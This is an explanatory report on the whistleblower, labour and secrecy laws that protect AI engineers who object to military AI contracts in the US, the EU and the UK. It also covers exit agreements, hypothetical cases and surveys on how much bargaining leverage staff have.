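The National Labor Relations Act protects American employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. Two engineers who jointly ask for the right to decline targeting work have a good argument that they are discussing their own working conditions. A petition that asks only for an end to a war probably falls outside the act, which is why the labour board's lawyers considered Microsoft's dismissals after the Gaza vigil lawful. The act does not protect independent contractors or supervisors, and many senior researchers supervise other people.

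The Supreme Court has protected some political appeals that affect employees as workers. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), it upheld employees' right to distribute a newsletter that discussed the minimum wage and a state's union laws. But in 1953 it allowed a broadcaster to dismiss technicians for handing out leaflets that attacked its programmes without mentioning their dispute with management. An AI engineer who publicly calls her company's model dangerous, without linking the danger to staff's working conditions, resembles those technicians more than the *Eastex* employees.

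California also forbids employers from using the threat of dismissal to control employees' political activities. That may protect a researcher who campaigns in her own time for a ban on autonomous weapons, but it gives her no right to release company documents or occupy an office.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act lets someone with a religious objection to weapons work ask for other duties. Federal guidelines extend this to moral beliefs held with the strength of religious convictions, though not to ordinary political opinions. The employer must accommodate the belief unless that would impose substantial costs on the business. A committed pacifist might therefore get a transfer from a military team, more easily at a large company than at a start-up with one contract.

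Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness, left an Indiana company after it moved him to a department that made tank turrets. The Supreme Court ruled in 1981 that the state could not deny him unemployment benefits. He had to show only that he had left because of his religious beliefs, not that the work was illegal.

### The European Union

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects employees, contractors and former staff who report breaches of certain EU laws. Since 2 August 2026, those laws have included the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's AI Office also runs a channel for anonymous reports. If an employee suffers harm after making a report, the employer is presumed to have retaliated. Employees cannot sign away the directive's protections.

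But the AI Act does not apply to systems placed on the market or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". An engineer in Munich could use the act to report that her company had concealed a serious fault in a general-purpose model sold in Europe, but not to report that a version made only for an army was helping to select targets. A product isn't excluded merely because soldiers are among its customers. It may be hard to tell whether a version is exclusively military when a company sells nearly the same model to everyone.

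Unlike the American laws above, the directive protects some disclosures to the press. An employee can normally go public if an official report has produced no appropriate action in time, or if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent or obvious danger. The directive does not override national rules on classified information. Member states may protect more kinds of report. France covers threats to the public interest as well as breaches of law, but not disclosures of defence secrets.

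### The United Kingdom

Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 is better suited to objections about military AI, because a worker may report a danger even if nobody has broken the law. She must reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several problems, such as a likely danger to "the health or safety of any individual". The danger can be outside Britain, so the wording could cover civilians near a foreign battlefield. However, no well-known case has applied it to the risks of lawful warfare. A tribunal would probably want evidence of a specific danger, such as a high error rate, rather than the fact that weapons hurt people.

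A disclosure to the employer is the easiest to protect. A worker can also go to an official "prescribed person", usually a regulator, if the matter is within that body's remit and she reasonably believes the information is substantially true. No British regulator has military AI as its main responsibility. Members of Parliament are prescribed persons too, but only for matters within another prescribed person's remit.

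Disclosure to a newspaper must meet stricter conditions. The worker must reasonably believe the information is true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must normally have raised the matter already or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. Going to the press must also be reasonable in the circumstances. The law provides a more direct route for exceptionally serious matters. A worker who commits a crime by making the disclosure, for example under the Official Secrets Act, loses the protection.

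If an employer dismisses someone mainly because of a protected disclosure, the dismissal is automatically unfair and the law sets no upper limit on compensation. British equality law separately protects philosophical beliefs, which can include pacifism. This may help a worker punished for pacifism, but it does not give the worker a right to decide which customers the company serves.

### When the information is classified

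Staff who want to report classified information need to raise a subject the law protects with someone authorised to receive it. The Pentagon's rules for contractors, *Subpart 203.9*, state that whistleblower law gives nobody a new right to disclose classified information. A recipient normally needs a security clearance and a reason to know the information. An inspector general's office can arrange a secure way to receive a report. Members of Congress are permitted recipients, and congressional committees have cleared staff and secure rooms, but sending classified information to a senator's office by ordinary email would break the rules.

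Secrecy also restricts complaints inside the company. An engineer may be unable to show the evidence to her manager, the head of the ethics committee or her own lawyer because they lack the necessary clearance. A review body such as the one Alex Turner proposed at Google would need cleared members before it could examine a secret use of AI.

Someone who gives classified information to a journalist may face prosecution under the Espionage Act of 1917, which allows up to ten years in prison for each such offence. Courts have not accepted a public-interest defence. Daniel Hale, who had worked for a contractor at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, gave a reporter secret documents about American drone strikes, and in 2021 a court sentenced him to 45 months in prison. An executive order forbids officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, but an employee who suspects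 they have done so must still challenge the classification through official channels.

The government can also withdraw a security clearance, which may end a contractor's career even if the company doesn't dismiss them. Federal law prohibits this as retaliation for a protected report, but courts are usually unwilling to review clearance decisions. The ban on reprisals by defence contractors also doesn't apply when a company obeys a mandatory order that an official had authority to give.

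These rules have a reasonable purpose, since details of how a model finds targets could help an enemy deceive it, and a junior engineer may not know which details matter. But official channels work best against conduct that officials would condemn. If an employee objects to a secret policy that the Pentagon's leaders and the relevant committees have approved, she may be able to report it safely but find that no one wants to act.

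### What exit agreements can and cannot forbid

Non-disclosure clauses restrict the release of confidential information, while non-disparagement clauses can forbid criticism based entirely on public facts. A former employee who called Google's published weapons policy cowardly would reveal no secret but might violate a non-disparagement clause.

Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements. Those who refused, or later broke the agreement, could lose shares they had already earned. Signers were also forbidden to mention that the agreements existed. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign.

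Sam Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take it back. Within days the company told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released most of them from the non-disparagement clause. Kokotajlo kept his equity, but the threat could have silenced people even if OpenAI never intended to carry it out, because former employees could not have known that.

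That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that whistleblower law did not help because many of the risks were not yet illegal. In July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's permission before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

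SEC Rule 21F-17 bars anyone from obstructing reports to the agency about possible securities violations, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It applies to both private and public companies. Employees of defence contractors cannot waive their rights under 10 U.S.C. 4701, and the Pentagon may not award contracts to companies whose confidentiality agreements restrict lawful reports of waste, fraud or abuse to its investigators. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* points out that developers cannot use non-disclosure or non-disparagement terms to override SB 53's protections. British law voids any term that would prevent a protected disclosure.

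A federal trade-secrets law also protects people who reveal a secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official solely to report a suspected breach of law. In 2023, the National Labor Relations Board ruled that employers may not offer most non-supervisory staff severance agreements that broadly ban criticism. Later boards can reverse such rulings, so this protection is less secure than a statute.

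None of these rules gives a former employee a general right to tell the public that a lawful contract is immoral, so a lifelong clause like Sofia Liguori's could still restrict opinions. A lifelong ban on criticism mainly protects the company's reputation, unlike a narrow ban on revealing technical secrets, which protects the work of everyone there.

### Three hypothetical cases

Suppose that, under a lawful Pentagon contract, a developer is retraining a general-purpose model to rank buildings as possible targets. A safety researcher in San Francisco, an engineer in London and a contractor with a security clearance each learn about it.

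The San Francisco researcher reads an unclassified project plan and thinks the company should not do the work. She can tell her manager or resign, but she probably has no whistleblower protection if she only objects. SB 53 is unlikely to help, even though it covers her job, because the project is lawful federal activity. She would be safer joining colleagues in asking for the right to refuse such tasks, since labour law may protect a request about their own duties. If she gave the plan to a newspaper, the company could dismiss her and might sue.

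Her position changes if she finds that the model labels one clinic in 20 as a military building, and that managers removed this result from a report the Pentagon relied on to approve a payment. She could then report suspected fraud to the Justice Department, or to the Pentagon's inspector general if the agreement counts as a contract. California law would also protect a report to a federal agency if she had reasonable cause to believe the company had broken the law. She should still avoid the press and ask a lawyer which documents she may copy.

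The London engineer sees the same error rate but no evidence that anyone hid it. British law may protect him if he tells his employer that the model is likely to endanger people, even though the project is legal. He would need to explain why the errors are likely to cause harm, because errors that analysts reliably catch may not endanger anyone. The EU directive would not normally protect his job in London. If managers ignored him, he might be able to go to a newspaper, but a tribunal would consider whether that was reasonable and whether he had broken a duty of confidence to the customer. An engineer who objected only to working for the American military would have a much weaker claim.

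The cleared contractor tests the finished system on a secret network. She discovers that operators have disabled a step, required by the contract, in which a person must approve each target. Her evidence is the strongest of the three, but she may share it with the fewest people. She can report a suspected abuse of authority or danger to public safety to the Pentagon's inspector general, to a cleared official who oversees the contract, or to a congressional committee through a secure channel. If her employer punishes her for reporting, 10 U.S.C. 4701 should apply, unless the customer is an intelligence agency. If she takes the same evidence to a reporter, she could go to prison even if everything she says is true.

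If the operators had kept the approval step and she simply thought the targeting was wrong, she could ask for other work or resign. Her duty of secrecy would continue after she left, so she could say publicly that she opposed using AI in targeting, but she could not reveal what she had seen that led her to that view.

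## How much leverage staff have, and what has changed since 2018

The law gives little protection to people who object to lawful military work, so their influence depends mostly on how much a dispute would harm their employer. Google gave up Project Maven in 2018 after thousands of staff protested, but in 2026 it signed a broader agreement with the Pentagon despite a letter from hundreds. AI staff may have lost leverage, as many people conclude, but the two contracts also differed in scope, secrecy and political setting, and two episodes at one company aren't enough to tell which difference mattered.

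### Belfield's explanation from 2020

In 2020, soon after staff had won several disputes, Belfield credited their successes to a shared culture and scarce skills. AI researchers published in the same places and met at the same few conferences, which made it easier to agree on a demand. About 4,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed a 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons.

Scarce skills gave AI staff bargaining power, meaning they could harm their employers by refusing to agree, while avoiding or withstanding the harm to themselves. Belfield thought four conditions favoured staff. Software needs constant maintenance, and large consumer companies depend on public goodwill more than Palantir does. Replacements were hard to find because demand for AI skills exceeded supply, and staff were willing to act. In a small British survey that he cites, 16 per cent of people working in AI had left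 a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of all technology workers. But the structure of bargaining favoured employers, because few staff belonged to unions and many had signed non-disclosure agreements.

Belfield had no direct measure of how scarce AI specialists were. The estimates he cites of their number range from about 22,400 to 300,000, so he argued mainly from their high pay. He also described how their leverage might weaken. Universities were training more people, companies might need less skilled staff as they moved from research to routine products, and members of a larger profession might agree on less.

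In an appendix, he treated staff as one of three "veto players", meaning that companies would work widely on autonomous weapons only if the government, managers and employees all agreed. That description fits Google's air gap well, since nine engineers could delay it by declining to build it. But under an "any lawful use" contract, staff have already trained the model by the time the Pentagon chooses a use for it, so the description fits poorly there. Employees also can't veto work at rival companies.

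### A comparison of 43 disputes

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 disputes over AI, on subjects from exam grades to facial recognition. The researchers found 87 candidates in news reports, a public database of AI incidents and two earlier academic studies. They kept cases in which identifiable people had made a specific demand of an identifiable organisation, and stopped adding cases when they no longer learned anything new from them. One researcher coded every case and two others each checked half. The three disagreed about 12 cases, which they settled by finding more evidence and discussing it.

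The researchers distinguish four levels of outcome: an affected person receives compensation or has a decision reversed; an organisation repairs or abandons the system; organisations or legislatures change their wider policies; or little or nothing changes. One case can have outcomes at several levels. The researchers classify Maven as both an abandonment and a policy change, because Google abandoned the project, but the Pentagon continued it. They list Project Nimbus as ongoing.

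In the study's case table, employees, unions or professional bodies took part in 14 of the 43 disputes. Seven of those 14 led an organisation to abandon a system, compared with nine of the other 29. These proportions don't estimate anyone's chance of winning, because the researchers chose the cases for depth and variety. The 14 also include disputes involving Houston teachers, Hollywood writers and doctors at Stanford. Only Maven and Nimbus concern technology staff who objected to military work, and the table omits Microsoft's partial withdrawal in 2025 and the disputes with the Pentagon in 2026.

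In the study, quick victories tended to come when the harm had already happened and could be traced to a particular decision, and the organisation had an easy alternative. In 2020 an algorithm lowered nearly 40 per cent of A-level grades in Britain, and within days the government went back to teachers' assessments. Objectors to military contracts often warn about harm that hasn't happened yet or that they can't see, and they ask a company to give up revenue. Pi and colleagues suggest that these objectors may get further by first gathering evidence and seeking procedural safeguards. Microsoft's case fits that advice, since the company acted on evidence about specific services after a year of more general demands.

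They attribute the failure of the Nimbus protests to Google's business interests and to a contract that prevents the company from withdrawing. The contract does make withdrawal expensive, but Google's managers agreed to it, so it resulted partly from their priorities and also influenced what they did later.

### What AI professionals think of military work

Staff can threaten to withhold their labour only if enough of them object. Three surveys of professionals suggest that how many object depends heavily on the task, though all three are more than five years old.

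*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 3,030 contacted, 524 (17 per cent) answered at least part of the survey in September and October 2019. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports a survey of people with AI skills at American companies, conducted for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Of the roughly 4,000 people emailed between March and May 2020, 160 (4 per cent) responded.

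The RAND Corporation surveyed software engineers at defence contractors and large Silicon Valley companies, along with graduates of leading computer science departments. It received 1,178 responses between December 2020 and April 2021, according to ExecutiveGov (2022). CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* puts the response rate at 1.1 per cent. The U.S. Department of Defense paid for the survey, according to its own filing, *Exploring Civil-Military Views Regarding AI and Related Technologies*.

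| Task | Survey | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting extreme weather for US disaster relief | Aiken and colleagues | 86% willing to work on it |
| Augmented-reality headsets to make US soldiers more effective | Aiken and colleagues | 42% willing to work on it |
| Military logistics software | Zhang and colleagues | 6% strongly opposed to other researchers working on it |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | Zhang and colleagues | 58% strongly opposed to other researchers working on them |
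| Lethal force by AI without supervision | RAND, reported by CSET | 71% uncomfortable |

The results are not directly comparable because the surveys asked different questions. Someone can be comfortable with a military use of AI and still not want to build AI for it.

Many respondents supported military work. In the 2020 survey, 38 per cent felt positive about working on AI projects funded by the Pentagon, nearly 40 per cent felt neutral and less than a quarter felt negative. People who had done such work were more positive, though some may have taken it because they already approved. A greater foreign threat would have made 40 per cent of those who felt positive more willing to do the work, but only 9 per cent of those who felt negative. Of those who felt negative, 45 per cent would have been more willing if the work had no combat use. In RAND's survey, nearly 90 per cent thought military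 force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies, but at least a third of respondents at three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI.

These figures are imprecise. Only 19 people in the 2020 survey answered the question about headsets for American soldiers, so the 42 per cent represents eight people. With sampling error alone, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 23 to 64 per cent. The low response rate is a bigger problem, because about 96 per cent of the people Aiken and colleagues emailed did not take part, and their views may have been quite different.

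Survey answers are also an uncertain guide to what people will do, because respondents can say they would resign without having to do it. In a survey of AI researchers by Zhang and colleagues, 31 per cent said they would resign or threaten to if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 25 per cent said they would speak out publicly. About a dozen people resigned from Google over Maven, though the comparison is loose because most Google employees are not AI researchers and Maven was not an autonomous weapon.

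Opposition is strongest to particular uses, but an "any lawful use" contract does not specify any. A researcher who would refuse to build an autonomous weapon may therefore never be given a task they would refuse. Many may also not know who funds their work, since only 17 per cent of respondents to the 2020 survey said they always knew.

Opinion may have changed since these surveys, because the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran have given people new reasons both to support military AI and to oppose it. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. Most ranked considerations such as pay, location and workplace culture above ethical issues, and one would take "an internship from Satan" to avoid homelessness. Those who had applied to companies whose conduct troubled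 them often said they wanted the money or saw no way to avoid unethical employers.

Belfield had suggested that university ethics courses might make the next generation more engaged. The surveyed students' institutions all taught AI ethics in some form, so the survey is evidence against his suggestion. The evidence is weak because the sample is small and students looking for a first job have much less choice than experienced AI researchers.

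### Why staff may have less leverage now

In 2020, 46 per cent of respondents to a survey by Aiken and colleagues thought their input mattered to their company's decisions about funding, and 35 per cent disagreed. Repeating the question today would directly measure how much influence staff think they have. Without that measure, the case that leverage has fallen rests on documented changes and the opinions of people involved.

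Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told the journalist Beatrice Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened technology workers and made it harder to organise. Laura Nolan said companies wanted to redirect money into AI and thought it might replace engineers. An anonymous DeepMind researcher agreed that automation was making internal resistance harder. People who fear for their jobs have more to lose by protesting, but neither Laura Nolan nor the researcher gave figures for AI researchers, who may be in much greater demand than other programmers. Zeki estimated that DeepMind was still hiring more AI researchers than it lost in 2026.

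Automation could both weaken and strengthen staff leverage. If 20 engineers with AI tools can do the work of 100, a company can more easily do without the other 80, but losing any one of the 20 would set the company back more.

Laura Nolan also said that Google responded to Maven by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Current employees could confirm the closures, but how much the closures affected protest is a matter of opinion. Alex Turner's petition still spread quickly through internal contacts in February 2026.

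The number of signatures is one of the few things outsiders can compare. About 5% of employees at Google's parent company, Alphabet, signed the Maven letter. The letter of April 2026 had drawn about 1,000 signatures by early May, roughly 0.5% of a workforce that had passed 180,000 by the end of 2024. This comparison probably exaggerates the decline, because the Maven letter gathered names for weeks while managers were still deciding, whereas the 2026 letter reached them only on the day of the signing. A smaller petition may also mean that fewer people object or that more are afraid to sign.

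The Pentagon has several AI suppliers to choose from. Nolan reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon have agreed to terms similar to those OpenAI, xAI and Google accepted. But the Pentagon also had alternatives in 2018, since companies besides Google worked on Maven. A bigger change is that the leading companies now sell general-purpose models that can do many of the same tasks.

Staff have tried to answer this by organising across companies. On the day of Anthropic's deadline in February, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) reported that two coalitions were urging employers to join Anthropic in refusing the Pentagon's demands. The coalitions included employees of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which later accepted the Pentagon's terms. American labour law makes such coordination difficult. *The Future of Tech Labor*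 (2025) explains that a union usually has to win a majority and gain recognition at one company at a time, whereas strikes in France and Italy led to bargaining across the technology sector. If an American union won the right to refuse military tasks at Google, that right would not extend to staff at OpenAI.

Managers have seen what happened to Anthropic, so government threats give them a new reason to resist their staff. But Google removed its weapons exclusion in February 2025, a year before the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, so the threats can't fully explain Google's change of direction.

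Companies already had a financial reason to want military work. In These Times' *AI's Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State* cites a study of military and intelligence contracts with major technology companies, in which the five largest between 2019 and 2022 totaled more than $62 billion. The government does not always spend a contract's full value, but this total is far larger than Google's share of Maven, which was $15 million.

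Observers disagree about whether staff are protesting less. Reis writes that resistance among AI workers seems to have lessened in recent years. In These Times, a labour magazine that openly sympathises with the protesters, says the movement has grown significantly since 2023 but still involves a small fraction of the workforce. Neither counts protests over time. Both could be partly right if the war in Gaza has led more cloud engineers to protest while the researchers who build the models now protest less.

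### The bargaining power of a few senior researchers

Layoffs among ordinary programmers do not make it easier to replace the few people who lead the work of developing a company's best models. Belfield cites a 2018 report that top specialists could earn millions of dollars a year. Turner planned his campaign against Google's Pentagon agreement around one such person, chief scientist Jeff Dean, and refers to Dean's "immense leverage" in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*.

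Outsiders can't easily test that description, because a senior researcher who threatened to leave would normally do so privately. Dean's departure in August had no known connection with the agreement, so it doesn't test the description either.

A senior researcher can also lose leverage without becoming easier to replace. Suppose, with invented figures, that losing a chief scientist would cost a company $2 billion in delays, and that government retaliation for refusing the Pentagon would cost it $30 billion in lost business. If managers think the chance of retaliation is 1 per cent, refusing has an expected cost of $300 million, and they should give in to the scientist. If the treatment of a rival persuades them that the chance is 10 per cent, the expected cost rises to $3 billion, and they should accept the scientist's departure.

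### What the public record leaves out

Outsiders hear mostly about staff who object publicly, because an employee who quietly changes companies, asks for a different assignment or ignores a recruiter's email usually leaves no public record. These quieter responses are probably much more common than protest. When Aiken and colleagues asked what people would do if their employer bid for a military project, 20 per cent said they would avoid working on it, while resigning and protesting in public were among the least popular answers. Some respondents said concerns about the Pentagon had already affected where they worked or which projects they took on. Clarifai moved two employees off Maven at their request, but outsiders know this only because its chief executive mentioned it while defending the contract.

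Contracts that a company never seeks are even harder to see. Managers who expect their staff to object may decide not to bid, and they have no reason to announce it. Google's withdrawal from the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest became public only after Bloomberg saw internal records.

News reports can make staff look less powerful than they are. In an invented example, 100 companies consider a military project, and 20 drop it because managers expect important staff to refuse. Of the 80 that go ahead, ten face public protests and one of those gives way. News reports would show one success in ten attempts, but staff would have changed the decision at 21 companies. News reports can also make staff look more powerful than they are. If employees at another 40 companies objected in private and managers ignored them, the reports would leave out those failures too.

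The same problem affects comparisons over time. People who object to military work may leave companies that do it, or never join them. Petitions at those companies would then attract fewer signatures, even if opinion across the profession stayed the same and each remaining objector was as hard to replace as before. From outside, this would look much like a workforce that had come to accept military work or had given up protesting. Records of transfer requests, declined job offers and abandoned bids would help researchers tell these explanations apart, but companies have little reason to release them.
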